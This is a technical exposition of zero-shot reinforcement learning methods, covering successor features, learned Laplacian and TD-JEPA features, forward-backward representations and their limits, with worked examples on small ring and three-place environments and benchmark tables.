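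The Q-values at place 0 confirm this. Going right has successor features φ(1) + φ(2) = (0.71, 1.71), and multiplying by z gives 0.43. Staying for one step before heading for the goal gives 0.21, and moving left first gives −0.07.

A reward outside the span can still lead to the optimal policy if the fitted reward ranks behaviours correctly. Goals on the ring have this property, but rewards with several parts may not. For example, with a reward of −3 at place 1 and 1 at place 2, the same two features send the agent to place 5, as the fitted direction did in the method of Park and colleagues. For single goals, the gap between the number of goals and the number of features needed grows quickly with the size of the environment. Touati and colleagues count one sine and one cosine for each dimension of a grid, so four features serve all 10,000 goals of a 100 × 100 grid.

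An agent on a flat floor whose features are its coordinates (x, y) can't use them to reach most goals, even though they describe its position completely. A weighted sum ax + by is a tilted plane, so its highest point always lies at the edge of the floor. In a corridor with integer positions from −3 to 3, where the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a goal at position 1 gives x a regression weight of 1/28, and the agent walks past the goal to position 3. With the goal at position 0, the weight is exactly 0 and the agent has no preference among positions. Adding a constant feature improves the fit but doesn't change where the agent goes.

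Touati and colleagues saw the same failure in their maze, where several standard ways of learning features produced no good policies. They attribute this to (x, y) already describing the state well, which left the learning with nothing to add. A representation can retain all the information about a state and still be useless for planning with successor features.

### Features when no task is known

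Hand-picked features require someone to foresee the tasks. A zero-shot agent has to learn its features from the log by some other criterion, and the ring illustrates one candidate. Replacing the cosine's value at each place with the average of its two neighbours gives the same cosine multiplied by 0.71, so the value 1 at place 0 becomes 0.71. Functions that such averaging only rescales are *eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian*, the operation that subtracts the neighbours' average from each value. Averaging leaves a constant function unchanged, multiplies the cosine and sine that go round once by 0.71, and reduces a cosine that goes round twice to 0. The first eigenfunctions, which have the largest multipliers, are thus the smoothest ways to vary over the environment.

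In a large environment, nobody can write these functions down, but a network can learn them from pairs of consecutive states. Touati and colleagues used this loss, which Wu, Tucker and Nachum proposed:

E‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖² + λ E[ (φ(s) · φ(s′))² − ‖φ(s)‖² − ‖φ(s′)‖² ]

The first term makes features similar for states one step apart. A φ that is the same everywhere would minimize this term alone. The second term uses two unrelated states s and s′ from the log to keep each feature at a standard size and different from the others. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall have nearly the same coordinates, but no logged step joins them. Laplacian features can therefore differ sharply across the wall, which planning requires.

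Touati and colleagues found that, among the successor-feature methods they compared, only the one using Laplacian features performed reliably. They concede that no precise theory links these features to performance on later tasks. The features also depend on how the policy that collected the data moved through the environment.

Other criteria for learning features preserve different information. An autoencoder keeps the information needed to reconstruct the state. An inverse model keeps the information needed to identify the action that led from one state to the next, so it drops things the agent can't influence. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) uses a diversity criterion, under which the features of the visited states should reveal which task vector the agent was following.

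A fourth option is to factor the transition probabilities into χ(s, a) · μ(s′) and use μ as features. Touati and colleagues prove that if this factorisation were exact with few features, successor features on μ would give optimal policies for any reward. Physical systems have no such factorisation, because a single short step barely changes the state. The transition matrix is then close to the identity, which can't be factored with few features. Patterns that shrink by factors of 0.99 and 0.999 per step are nearly indistinguishable after one step, but they contribute about 100 and 1,000 when summed over a long future with a discount near 1. This favours learning features from long-run predictions.

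### Learning features and predictions together

All these methods fit φ by one criterion and ψ by another. Di Ventura and colleagues call the resulting dependence of ψ on φ "the curse of φ": nothing ensures that the chosen features allow accurate successor features, and errors may compound across the two stages. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that if both are trained at once, the quantity ψ is supposed to predict changes whenever φ does. The Bellman equation then also has a trivial solution in which both are zero.

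Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, train them jointly anyway. Their agent has a state encoder e, which prepares the state for the other networks, and a task encoder φ, whose outputs are the features that express rewards. A robot may need its joint velocities for control while its tasks concern only its place in the building, so the two encoders can keep different information. A predictor T takes the encoded state, an action and z, and learns by minimising

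E‖ T(e(s), a, z) − φ̄(s′) − γ T̄(e(s′), a′, z) ‖²

where a′ is the action π_z takes at s′, and the bars mark slowly updated copies that serve as fixed targets. This is the Bellman equation for successor features, so T learns to be ψ. The loss trains e as well as T. A second loss with the encoders' roles exchanged trains φ, along with a second predictor. The policy maximises T(e(s), a, z) · z, and z comes from the usual regression.

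To explain what prevents the collapse to zero, Bagatella and colleagues analyse a simplified version with linear predictors, which they re-solve exactly before every small change to the encoders. They prove that the covariance of each encoder's outputs then stays constant, so outputs that start out varied remain varied. The working algorithm also includes a penalty like the second term of the Laplacian loss. Another theorem connects the training to a compact approximation of the policies' successor measures, but it assumes that under every policy a step from one state to another is as likely as the step back. The policy "go right to place 2 and stay" violates this assumption, as does any policy that heads for a goal and stops. Bagatella and colleagues leave learning objectives that avoid the assumption to future work.

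The experiments cover 65 tasks and 13 datasets, each in two versions, one with body sensors and one with camera images. The control tasks are scored by return, up to 1,000, and have high-coverage logs. The goal tasks, which involve mazes and object manipulation, are scored by percentage of successes and have low-coverage logs. BYOL-γ, an earlier method that Bagatella and colleagues adapted to the zero-shot setting, learns features by predicting the future of the logged behaviour.

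| Average score | TD-JEPA | BYOL-γ | Forward-backward | Hilbert | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, images | 629 | 582 | 456 | 391 | 293 |
| Control, sensors | 661 | 645 | 648 | 620 | 591 |
| Goals, images | 41.3 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| Goals, sensors | 38.0 | 30.4 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 14.8 |

TD-JEPA has a clear gain only on control from images. In the other three rows, it is roughly level with the best rival, which is BYOL-γ on goals from images and the forward-backward agent in both rows with sensors. Neither rival matches TD-JEPA in all four rows, and this consistency is an advantage when nobody knows the tasks in advance. Within the averages, the differences between agents are sometimes large. With body sensors, the forward-backward agent solved 51.6% of the tasks in a maze whose log came from exploration, while TD-JEPA solved 20.2%. When a robot arm had to move a single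 cube, BYOL-γ succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and TD-JEPA in 34.2%.

The comparison looks fair to the rival methods. Bagatella and colleagues tuned every method over similar ranges and gave each one an explicit state encoder, which raised the Hilbert method's image scores to 1.3 times the published results. Laplacian features still did badly on the goal-reaching tasks with sensor inputs, possibly because they reflect only the movements in the logs, which cover less of the environment in these tasks. A simpler TD-JEPA with one shared encoder came close to the full version with separate encoders, so most of the benefit seems to come from the joint loss.

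## Forward-backward representations

Successor features depend on a choice of features, and even TD-JEPA uses a separate loss to learn them. In 2021, Touati and Ollivier removed this choice by learning the successor measure itself. Since M is far too large to store as a table, they replace it with a product of two learned functions:

M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) ρ(x)

F and B each return a list of d numbers, and ρ(x) is the share of the log's states that are x. The *forward representation* F describes where policy π_z leads after action a in state s. The *backward representation* B describes how the agent can get to x. A large product means that the agent will visit x often compared with how often x occurs in the log. The policies follow the same rule as in universal successor features:

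π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z

A *forward-backward representation* is a pair F and B that satisfies both conditions for every z.

### From a reward to a policy

When a reward r arrives, the agent averages B over states from the log, weighting each state by its reward:

z_r = E[ r(s) B(s) ]

It then follows the policy with this label. Touati and Ollivier prove that this policy is optimal if the factorisation is exact:

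1. The Q-values of any policy π_z are M r, which equals F(s, a, z) · Σₓ ρ(x) B(x) r(x). The sum is z_r, so Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z_r.
2. For the policy labelled z_r, the Q-values are therefore F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.
3. By definition, this policy takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. It is greedy with respect to its own Q-values, and such a policy is optimal.

The corresponding argument for successor features assumed that the reward lies in the span of the features. Here r can be any bounded reward, but the argument depends entirely on the factorisation being exact, which in general requires a very large d.

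Zheng and colleagues use an environment with three places that is small enough to solve by hand. From place 0, the agent can stay, go to place 1 or go to place 2. It can never leave places 1 and 2. Let the discount be 0.5, let each place make up a third of the log, and let

B(0) = (3, 0, 0), B(1) = (0, 3, 0), B(2) = (0, 0, 3)

The factor 3 cancels ρ = 1/3, so F(s, a, z) has to be the list of discounted visits to the three places. For the same reason, z_r is simply the list of rewards. With −3 at place 1 and 1 at place 2, z_r = (0, −3, 1), and the three actions at place 0 compare as follows:

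| Action at place 0 | F(0, a, z_r) | F · z_r |
|---|---|---|
| stay | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| go to 1 | (0, 2, 0) | −6 |
| go to 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |

Going to place 2 scores highest. The entry for staying already assumes this choice, because it describes an agent that spends one step at place 0, then moves to place 2 and remains there. F is consistent with the policy, so this is a valid solution.

If the reward is 1 at place 0 and 0 elsewhere, the best policy is to stay, and F(0, stay, z) becomes (2, 0, 0). F needs z as an input because the same action in the same state leads to different future states under different policies.

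For a known goal g, the agent can skip the averaging and set z = B(g), since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. To make the agent avoid a state, Touati and Ollivier subtract that state's B vector. In the three-place example, B(2) − 3B(1) is (0, −9, 3), which is three times the z_r above. Adding task vectors works where adding the Q-values of separate goals fails, because the agent evaluates F at the combined z. Touati and Ollivier used such sums to make agents avoid forbidden areas in mazes and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and to send them to the nearer of two goals. They illustrate these tasks with sample trajectories and report success rates only for single goals.

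In practice, F · B only approximates M/ρ. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the absolute error averages at most ε over the log's states, for every starting state and action, the policy's return is within 3ε · max|r| / (1 − γ) of the best possible. The factor 3/(1 − γ) is 6 when γ = 0.5 and 300 when γ = 0.99. A finer bound depends only on errors at states and actions one step away from the best policy's path, so large errors elsewhere may not reduce the return.

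Step 1 of the proof also provides a fallback when z_r is unlike any task vector from training. F(s, a, z) · z_r gives the value of any other policy π_z on the new reward, so the agent can compare several policies familiar from training, as in generalised policy improvement. Touati and Ollivier did not need this fallback in their experiments.

### The training loop

Training uses the two networks F and B, slowly updated copies F̄ and B̄, and usually a policy network. Touati and colleagues repeat these steps, in batches:

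1. Draw a transition (s, a, s′) from the log, another state x independently of it, and a random task vector z.
2. Find the action a′ that π_z takes at s′.
3. Adjust F and B to reduce the loss given below.
4. Adjust B to keep E[BBᵀ] close to the identity matrix, so that its d outputs have a standard size and are uncorrelated.
5. Adjust the policy network so that its action at s has a higher F · z.
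6. Move F̄ and B̄ slightly towards F and B.

The loss in step 3 is

E[ ( F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(x) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ]

The training loss comes from the Bellman equation for the successor measure. In this equation, the visits to x from now on equal 1 if x is the next state, plus γ times the visits from the next step onwards. The first term of the loss makes predictions at consecutive steps consistent, as in temporal-difference learning. On its own, this term would allow every prediction to be 0, so the second term raises the predicted visits to the state the agent has just reached.

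A simpler loss would compare x with s′ and add 1 when they match. When states vary continuously, the two almost never match, so the network would learn nothing about where actions lead. Expanding the square in the Bellman error replaces this comparison with an average over next states, and every transition supplies a next state. The frequencies ρ also cancel, so the trainer can sample from the log without knowing ρ.

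Step 4 is necessary because predictions depend only on the product of F and B. Doubling B and halving F changes no prediction, so without a constraint one network's outputs could grow while the other's shrink. In the example with three places, normalising divides B by √3 and multiplies F by √3, which does not change any policy.

The task vectors z don't come from the logged data, so training can combine each transition with any number of them. Touati and Ollivier drew them from a rescaled normal distribution. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually lie on a sphere of radius √d. Fixing the length of z this way loses nothing, since the length doesn't affect which policy is best.

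Step 5 is needed only for continuous actions. Touati and Ollivier used a few discrete actions, so they could compare them all. As with successor features, Touati and colleagues focused training on F(s, a, z) · z. Here they did so by adding a loss, because the main loss covers F(s, a, z) · z′ for all pairs of task vectors.

### The circular dependency

F should predict where π_z leads, but π_z is the policy that maximises F · z. Suppose that, on the three places, F starts out describing the policy "always stay". For z = (0, −3, 1), staying has F = (2, 0, 0) and scores 0, while going to place 2 scores 2, so the policy switches to going there. The old entry for staying is then wrong, and training has to change it to (1, 0, 1). One correction is enough here, but in a large environment each correction to F can change the policies at many states, which alters what F should predict elsewhere.

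Ordinary Q-learning has a similar loop, but repeated exact updates always converge because each one shrinks the largest error by at least a factor γ. Zheng and colleagues prove that the update for forward-backward representations lacks this property. For example, with a reward of 1 at place 1 and 0.99 at place 2, the best policy goes to place 1, and F for staying is (1, 1, 0). If the reward at place 2 rises to 1.01, F for staying jumps to (1, 0, 1), although the value of the best policy barely changes. Q-learning estimates only that value, whereas F estimates the visits, which can change completely after a tiny change in z or in F itself.

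Training may still converge without this guarantee. Zheng and colleagues leave the question open, and other proof techniques may settle it. In their test on the three-state environment, they trained for 100,000 steps on a version of the loss that uses the true successor measures as targets. The error in the predicted ratio M/ρ levelled off at about 0.04. When they instead predicted only the future of one fixed policy, which removes the circularity, errors fell below one millionth. An error of 0.04 need not produce bad behaviour, but it is surprising with only three states and exact targets.

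### The relation to successor features

Rescale B by the inverse of its covariance matrix:

φ(x) = E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ B(x)

Touati and colleagues show that F(s, a, z) then gives exactly the successor features of φ under π_z. These are Σₓ M(s, a, x) φ(x), and substituting the factorisation for M gives

Σₓ M(s, a, x) φ(x) = E[φBᵀ] F = E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ E[BBᵀ] F = F

In the three-place example, E[BBᵀ] is 3 times the identity, so φ is 1 in the entry for the current place and 0 in the others. The successor features of φ are the visit counts in the table. Regressing a reward on φ gives the same task vector as averaging r(s)B(s). If B is normalised so that E[BBᵀ] is the identity, φ equals B.

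A forward-backward agent learns a set of features and their successor features from one loss. However, features and their successor features don't always satisfy the forward-backward equation. For example, the all-zero solution that TD-JEPA has to prevent satisfies the equation for successor features. It can't satisfy the forward-backward equation, because F = B = 0 would make the discounted visits add up to 0 instead of 1/(1 − γ).

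Touati and colleagues argue that forward-backward representations have less of an advantage over successor features than the theorem for "any reward" appears to give them. In a continuous environment, an exact factorisation needs infinitely many dimensions. With finite d, both methods are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. Touati and Ollivier prove this for a given B, assuming F is flexible enough and has reached a stationary point of the loss for every z. The policy is then optimal for r_B, the closest reward to r within the span of B, and its shortfall on the true reward is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between r and r_B.

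Any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with B counts as zero. If B kept only its first two numbers for each of the three places, B(2) would be (0, 0), so a reward at place 2 could not affect z or the agent's behaviour.

The remaining advantage is practical. A designer can increase d without inventing another criterion for features, and the loss favours features that help predict long-run visits. For one policy, the best d-dimensional fit keeps the d largest singular components of its successor measure. But all policies share one B, so it usually can't be the best fit for each.

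A designer who knows which part of the state matters can also give B only that part as input. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave F the screen images but gave B only the player's position. Because B is learned, the method can in principle represent any function of position, not just weighted sums of the coordinates. It could not represent a reward for eating a particular ghost, since B receives no information about ghosts.

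### Actions that the log doesn't contain

In step 2 of the training loop, a′ comes from the current policy and may never occur in the log at that state, in which case F's output for it is a guess. The policy maximises F · z, so it tends to pick actions whose value F · z overestimates, and minimising the loss then spreads the error to earlier states. For example, if the log has no transition from place 0 to place 1, overestimating the value of that move also raises the estimated value of staying at place 0, by half as much.

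Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, found this pattern in a maze. As the log became smaller or less varied, the predicted values rose while the returns stayed low. Their remedy adapts conservative Q-learning, a method for single tasks, by adding a penalty to the forward-backward loss:

α ( E[F(s, a, z) · z, a from μ] − E[F(s, a, z) · z, a from the log] − H(μ) )

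The distribution μ gives more weight to the actions that currently have the highest values, and its entropy H(μ) keeps it from concentrating on one action. Minimising the penalty lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of logged ones, for every sampled z. Jeen and colleagues found that results were fragile when the penalty's strength α was fixed, so they adjust it during training.

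A second version penalises F · B(x) instead of F · z, which lowers the predicted visits to every state after an unfamiliar action. This is cautious only if rewards can't be negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. If place 1 has a reward of −3, predicting fewer visits there makes the unfamiliar action look safer. Penalising F · z doesn't have this problem.

To illustrate the first version, Jeen and colleagues deleted all leftward actions from the log of a maze in which an agent starts at the upper left and has to reach one of two goals. The remaining data was enough to solve both tasks. The conservative agent reached both goals, but the original method reached neither, even in its best run. However, a conservative agent may ignore an unlogged action that would have worked well. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies extrapolation to unlogged actions as a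 source of error in offline forward-backward training.

### Regularising a humanoid towards human movement

A simulated humanoid has many joints, and most combinations of joint movements make it fall over. Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, therefore combined forward-backward learning with motion-capture recordings of people, which have no reward or task labels. Their method, FB-CPR, adds *conditional policy regularisation*. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a discriminator that takes the task vector as an input and keeps the policies close to the demonstrations. The discriminator is a network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour apart from the recordings. The policy is trained both to achieve a high F · z and to move in ways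 that the discriminator can't distinguish from a person's movement.

FB-CPR also has the agent collect its own experience in the simulator during training, rather than relying only on a fixed log. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* therefore labels it an "oracle" when comparing it with methods that lack these advantages.

The regularisation narrows the range of rewards that the agent can optimise. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the agent struggles with tasks far from the recordings, such as movements on the ground, and that falling and standing sometimes look unnatural. The agent also observes only its own body, so it can't navigate a room or handle objects, and B can't encode a reward that depends on the position of a cup or another person. The researchers suggest richer observations, but add that harder tasks might require planning or fast adaptation at test time.

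### Searching over policies at test time

Di Ventura and colleagues note that the agent doesn't have to search for a policy if each policy is labelled with a reward, but this labelling also creates the circular dependency. *Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) labels policies independently of rewards, so the agent does have to search.

Their starting point is that all successor measures in an environment obey one set of linear equations, the *Bellman flow* equations. These say that the visits to a state must equal the visits that arrive from elsewhere, plus the starting visit. No policy appears in them. The solutions therefore form a flat surface, and every successor measure has the form

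M = Φ w + b

where Φ and b are the same for all policies and the coordinates w identify one policy. On the three places, discounted visits from place 0 always add up to 2. Any policy's visits can be written as

(2, 0, 0) + w₁ (−1, 1, 0) + w₂ (−1, 0, 1)

with w₁ and w₂ at least 0 and adding up to at most 2. For the reward (0, −3, 1), the return is −3w₁ + w₂. This is greatest at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, which means going to place 2 at once. In general, the agent looks for the w that maximises the return, subject to no state having a negative number of visits. This is a *linear programme*, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and its solution gives the Q-values of the best policy.

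Agarwal and colleagues need a varied set of policies to learn Φ and b. To generate them, they combine an integer z with a code for the state and use the result to seed a random choice of action. Each z defines one deterministic policy, which doesn't need to be stored. A network w(z) learns the coordinates, using a temporal-difference loss much like the one above. Training never takes the action with the highest predicted value, so it avoids both the circular dependency and the overestimation caused by maximising.

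Random policies rarely take the agent far, though. On the eight-place ring, only 2 in 81 take it from place 0 to the opposite side, because that takes four moves in the same direction. This doesn't matter with exact learning and enough dimensions, since purposeful policies lie on the same flat surface as random ones. But when Φ is approximate, the agent has to extrapolate from aimless behaviour to the purposeful behaviour that users want.

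The gain in generality is also smaller in practice. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the method of Agarwal and colleagues relaxes the assumption of linear rewards but requires a discrete codebook of policies. In their continuous-control experiments, however, Agarwal and colleagues factor Φ into two parts and use one as features for expressing rewards. They reply that these features can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the state, but the same is true of B, and a fixed number of features still spans a limited family of rewards. With continuous actions, their general procedure also learns a policy from the Q-values after solving for w. If this happens once the reward is known, it is further learning, which the definition of Touati and colleagues excludes.

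## Whether one representation can serve every reward

Touati and Ollivier proved that an agent with an exact forward-backward representation acts optimally for any bounded reward. But for a designer to train an agent once and then give it any reward, an exact factorisation must exist, a finite network must be able to represent it, training must find it, and the log must cover the states and actions that matter for that reward. An exact factorisation exists in any environment with finitely many states, as the example with three places showed, but its size is the first problem.

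### The size of an exact representation

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact representation needs at least one dimension for every combination of state and action, or d ≥ |S × A|. They prove this by comparing the *ranks* of two tables. A table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

1. For a fixed policy, the successor measure is M = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹. Here P holds the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to each other pair in one step, and I is the identity matrix.
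2. Multiplying a list of numbers x by P replaces each entry with an average of entries of x. The largest entry of γPx is therefore smaller than the largest entry of x, so x − γPx can't be zero unless x is.
3. This means that I − γP has an inverse, and M has full rank, with one independent row for each state-action pair.
4. The products F · B form a table that comes from multiplying a matrix with d columns by a matrix with d rows. Its rank is at most d.
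5. The two tables can match only if d ≥ |S × A|.

Subtracting γ times the value at the next step from each of a policy's Q-values recovers the whole reward. But a forward-backward agent computes its Q-values from z, a list of d averages, which can't preserve more than d independent reward levels.

The ring has 24 state-action pairs, so an exact representation needs 24 dimensions if rewards can depend on the action. If rewards depend only on the place, it needs 8, and the environment with three places needs 3. A 100 × 100 grid needs 10,000, although four features were enough for all of its single goals. Continuous states require infinitely many dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a bigger network doesn't help, because z is an input to F and would have to be infinitely long.

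A rank counts every independent row equally, but some parts of a reward may matter much more than others. For example, a policy on the ring might move left or right at random, with a discount of 0.99. Its successor measure (counting the present place, without the factor 1 − γ) multiplies a constant reward by 100, a cosine with one cycle around the ring by 3.3, and a reward that alternates between 1 and −1 by only 0.5. None of these factors is zero, which is what full rank means, but a small representation of this policy could drop the alternating part with little error. However, an agent that steps onto a place with reward 1 and stays there earns 100 from the same alternating reward. A part of the reward that hardly affects one policy's value can therefore decide which policy is best.

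### Rewards that vanish

When d is too small, some nonzero rewards produce a task vector of zero. Zheng and colleagues use this to show that the errors in predicted values can be arbitrarily large. For such a reward, the agent predicts a value of F · 0 = 0, and scaling up the reward scales up the true value by the same factor but leaves the prediction at 0.

The ring shows how this affects behaviour. Give the agent the two features cos(πs/4) and sin(πs/4), with which it reaches every single goal optimally. Now let the reward be 1 at place 0 and 0.9 at place 4, on the opposite side. The regression adds an arrow towards place 0 to a slightly shorter arrow in the opposite direction, and they nearly cancel:

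z = 2 · (1 · φ(0) + 0.9 · φ(4)) / 8 = (0.025, 0)

| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted reward | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.025 | −0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |

Place 4 has the lowest fitted reward on the ring. An agent at place 3 could step to place 4 and stay there, earning 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8. Instead, it takes three steps the other way to place 0, which earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 0.5. If it starts at place 4, it leaves and earns 0.25.

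The short horizon contributes to this failure. With a discount of 0.99, walking from place 3 to place 0 would be the right choice, earning 98 against 90. But when both rewards are 1, the arrows cancel and z is (0, 0) at any discount. Every action then scores 0, as it would if nobody had supplied a reward. The agent therefore gets no information about the preference of a partner who wants to be at one of the two places and would be equally happy with either.

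A large error in predicted values doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. For example, these two features also turn a constant reward into the zero vector, which does no harm because every policy earns the same. If a reward r gives the zero vector, so does −r, and the agent acts the same way for both. A policy that is best for r is worst for −r, so the agent must act suboptimally for at least one of them unless all policies are equally good. The loss grows in proportion to the size of the reward, so it can be arbitrarily large only if rewards can grow without limit. Even for rewards of a fixed size, though, the agent can lose most of what it could have earned.

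Adding a cosine that completes two cycles around the ring fixes the example, because it equals 1 at both place 0 and place 4. When the rewards at those places are equal, the agent now heads for the nearer one. The alternating reward still gives the zero vector, and some nonzero reward always will as long as there are fewer features than places.

### Whether training finds the representation

F and the policies depend on each other, so training may not reach a correct solution even with enough dimensions. Whether training converges is an open question. A convergence proof also can't assume a unique solution, because rotating F, B and the task vectors together gives another correct solution with the same behaviour.

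In their three-state test, Zheng and colleagues also checked whether F stays the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to it. Any correct F must stay the same, because neither change affects the best policy. At the end of training, the Q-values still violated this condition with an error of 10⁻⁴, and the policies differed from the optimal ones by a KL divergence of 10⁻². Errors this small may never change which action scores highest.

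Zheng and colleagues propose *one-step FB*, which removes the circular dependency with two changes. F no longer takes z as an input, and the training loss uses the next action from the log instead of one from the agent's policy. F and B therefore describe the future under a single policy, the one that produced the log, and this target stays fixed throughout training. The agent still learns a policy for every z by choosing actions with a high F(s, a) · z, and an added term keeps the policy close to the logged actions. At deployment, the agent computes z from reward samples as before. One-step FB's errors nearly vanished in the test with three states, although predicting a single policy is also an easier problem.

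What one-step FB gives up is the ability to plan around its own later choices. It scores each action as if the agent will go back to behaving like the log straight afterwards. Suppose the log comes from an agent on the ring that nearly always goes right, with just enough other moves to include all 24 transitions. The reward is 1 at place 1 and −3 at place 2. From place 0, the best plan is to step right to place 1 and stay, which earns 2. One-step FB computes approximately:

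| Action at place 0 | Future that F assumes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right | places 1, 2, 3, … | 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 |
| stay | places 0, 1, 2, … | 1/2 − 3/4 = −0.25 |
| left | places 7, 0, 1, 2, … | 1/4 − 3/8 = −0.125 |

The agent goes left until it reaches place 3, just past the penalty, and stays there with a return of 0. This happens even though the log is complete, and even if F and B are exact. Di Ventura and colleagues explain more generally that a log covering all states and actions is enough to find an optimal policy if the agent can choose among policies that include one. They add that if the agent has learned only the logged policy, coverage alone guarantees nothing, and the result also depends on the order in which that policy visits states.

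One-step FB nevertheless did well in experiments. Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods on 46 tasks in ten domains, with eight random seeds per task, or four for image-based tasks. They reimplemented every method and used the same settings across methods wherever possible. "Best other" is the highest score among the five remaining methods.

| Domain | Original FB | One-step FB | Best other |
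|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Manipulating a scene | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Manipulating a scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

One-step FB beat the original in eight domains and had the best or nearly the best score in five. Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 24% in their summary, without saying what they compared it with, and a score 1.4 times the original's in their results. The mean of the ten ratios in the table is 1.43, but it depends heavily on the quadruped and on domains with very low scores. In the cube-moving domain, for example, a rise from 2 to 3 counts as a 50% improvement, although another method scored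 30.

Surprisingly, the method with the weaker guarantee does better. Perhaps one step of improvement is enough when the log comes from varied exploration. Taking the next action from the log may also help, because it avoids guesses about unlogged actions, which Jeen and colleagues had identified as a cause of failure in the original method. The experiment removes the circular dependency and changes the source of the next action at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the dependency alone hurts performance.

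An agent can also miss a reward because of gaps in its log. It computes z by averaging over logged states, so a state missing from the log contributes nothing. If place 4 is missing, a reward there gives the zero vector, even when the agent has eight dimensions. Setting z = B(4) to make place 4 the goal avoids the average, but B was never trained on that place, so B(4) is unreliable.

### Three sources of error

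Di Ventura and colleagues put these failures into a common form. They bound the loss in value from using a zero-shot policy, compared with the best policy for the true reward, by a sum:

loss ≤ C₁ · inference error + C₂ · reward error + C₃ · approximation error

The *inference error* arises when the procedure that selects a policy can't reach the best one, even if everything else is correct. The *reward error* is the difference between the true reward and the one that the task vector stands for. The *approximation error* comes from limited data and training, which leave the learned predictions imperfect. The families of methods differ in which errors they can make:

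| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with stored policies | The best policy isn't stored | The reward isn't a weighted sum of features | Errors in each policy's ψ |
| Universal successor features | None | As above | Errors in ψ across all z |
| Forward-backward | F · B doesn't match M/ρ exactly | None | Errors in the learned F and B |
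| Direct methods | None | Different rewards share a code | Errors in the learned Q-values |

The "none" for the reward error of forward-backward representations partly reflects how errors are classified. If a reward vanishes because B has too few dimensions, this is counted as an inference error, which Di Ventura and colleagues acknowledge is closely related to the reward error of successor features. Direct methods give two rewards with the same code the same policy, so the harm depends on how much the best policies for those rewards differ.

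Bounds like this one can be too loose to predict behaviour. For successor features, C₂ is 2/(1 − γ), or 4 on the ring. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the largest gap between the true and the fitted reward is 0.975, so the bound allows a loss of 3.9. No policy can earn more than 2 in this example, so every policy satisfies the bound. An agent that starts at place 4 actually loses 1.55. With a single reward of 1 at place 2, the gap is 0.75 and the bound allows a loss of 3, but the policy is optimal.

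In a four-room grid world, Di Ventura and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off for forward-backward representations as for successor features. The inference error was the largest. As the number of dimensions grew, it fell because the factorisation came closer to being exact, but the approximation error rose, and the total error stayed similar to that of the other methods. Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch". They tested a simple model with one adjustable bump per training task instead of a neural network, so the balance could differ in larger agents.

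The experiment also helps explain why agents perform worse when the rewards at deployment differ from those in training. If an agent relies on stored policies, none of them suits the new reward, while universal successor features and forward-backward representations make less accurate predictions for unfamiliar task vectors. In both cases, the agent's performance depends on which rewards its designer expected.

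### Averages and priors over rewards

Researchers usually judge a zero-shot agent by its average return over a set of test tasks. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, takes this average as the thing to optimise. If β is the probability distribution from which rewards come, the agent should maximise

E[ return of π_z on r ], with r drawn from β and z computed from r

The distribution β is a *prior* over rewards, and an agent with a short task vector z must depend on it. Many rewards share each z, so the agent must use one policy for all of them. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given z is the optimal one for the average of the rewards that share it, weighted by how likely each is under β. This follows because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return on their average.

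Successor features treat z as the fitted reward φ · z. Ollivier shows that this is the right average if the prior β is *white noise*, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Other priors lead to other policies from the same features. Suppose every task on the ring gives 1 at some place and 0.9 at the opposite place. Then z = (0.025, 0) can only come from the reward with 1 at place 0, and an agent trained for this prior would correctly step from place 3 to place 4. The two features therefore contain enough information here, and the failure comes from interpreting z as if rewards were white noise.

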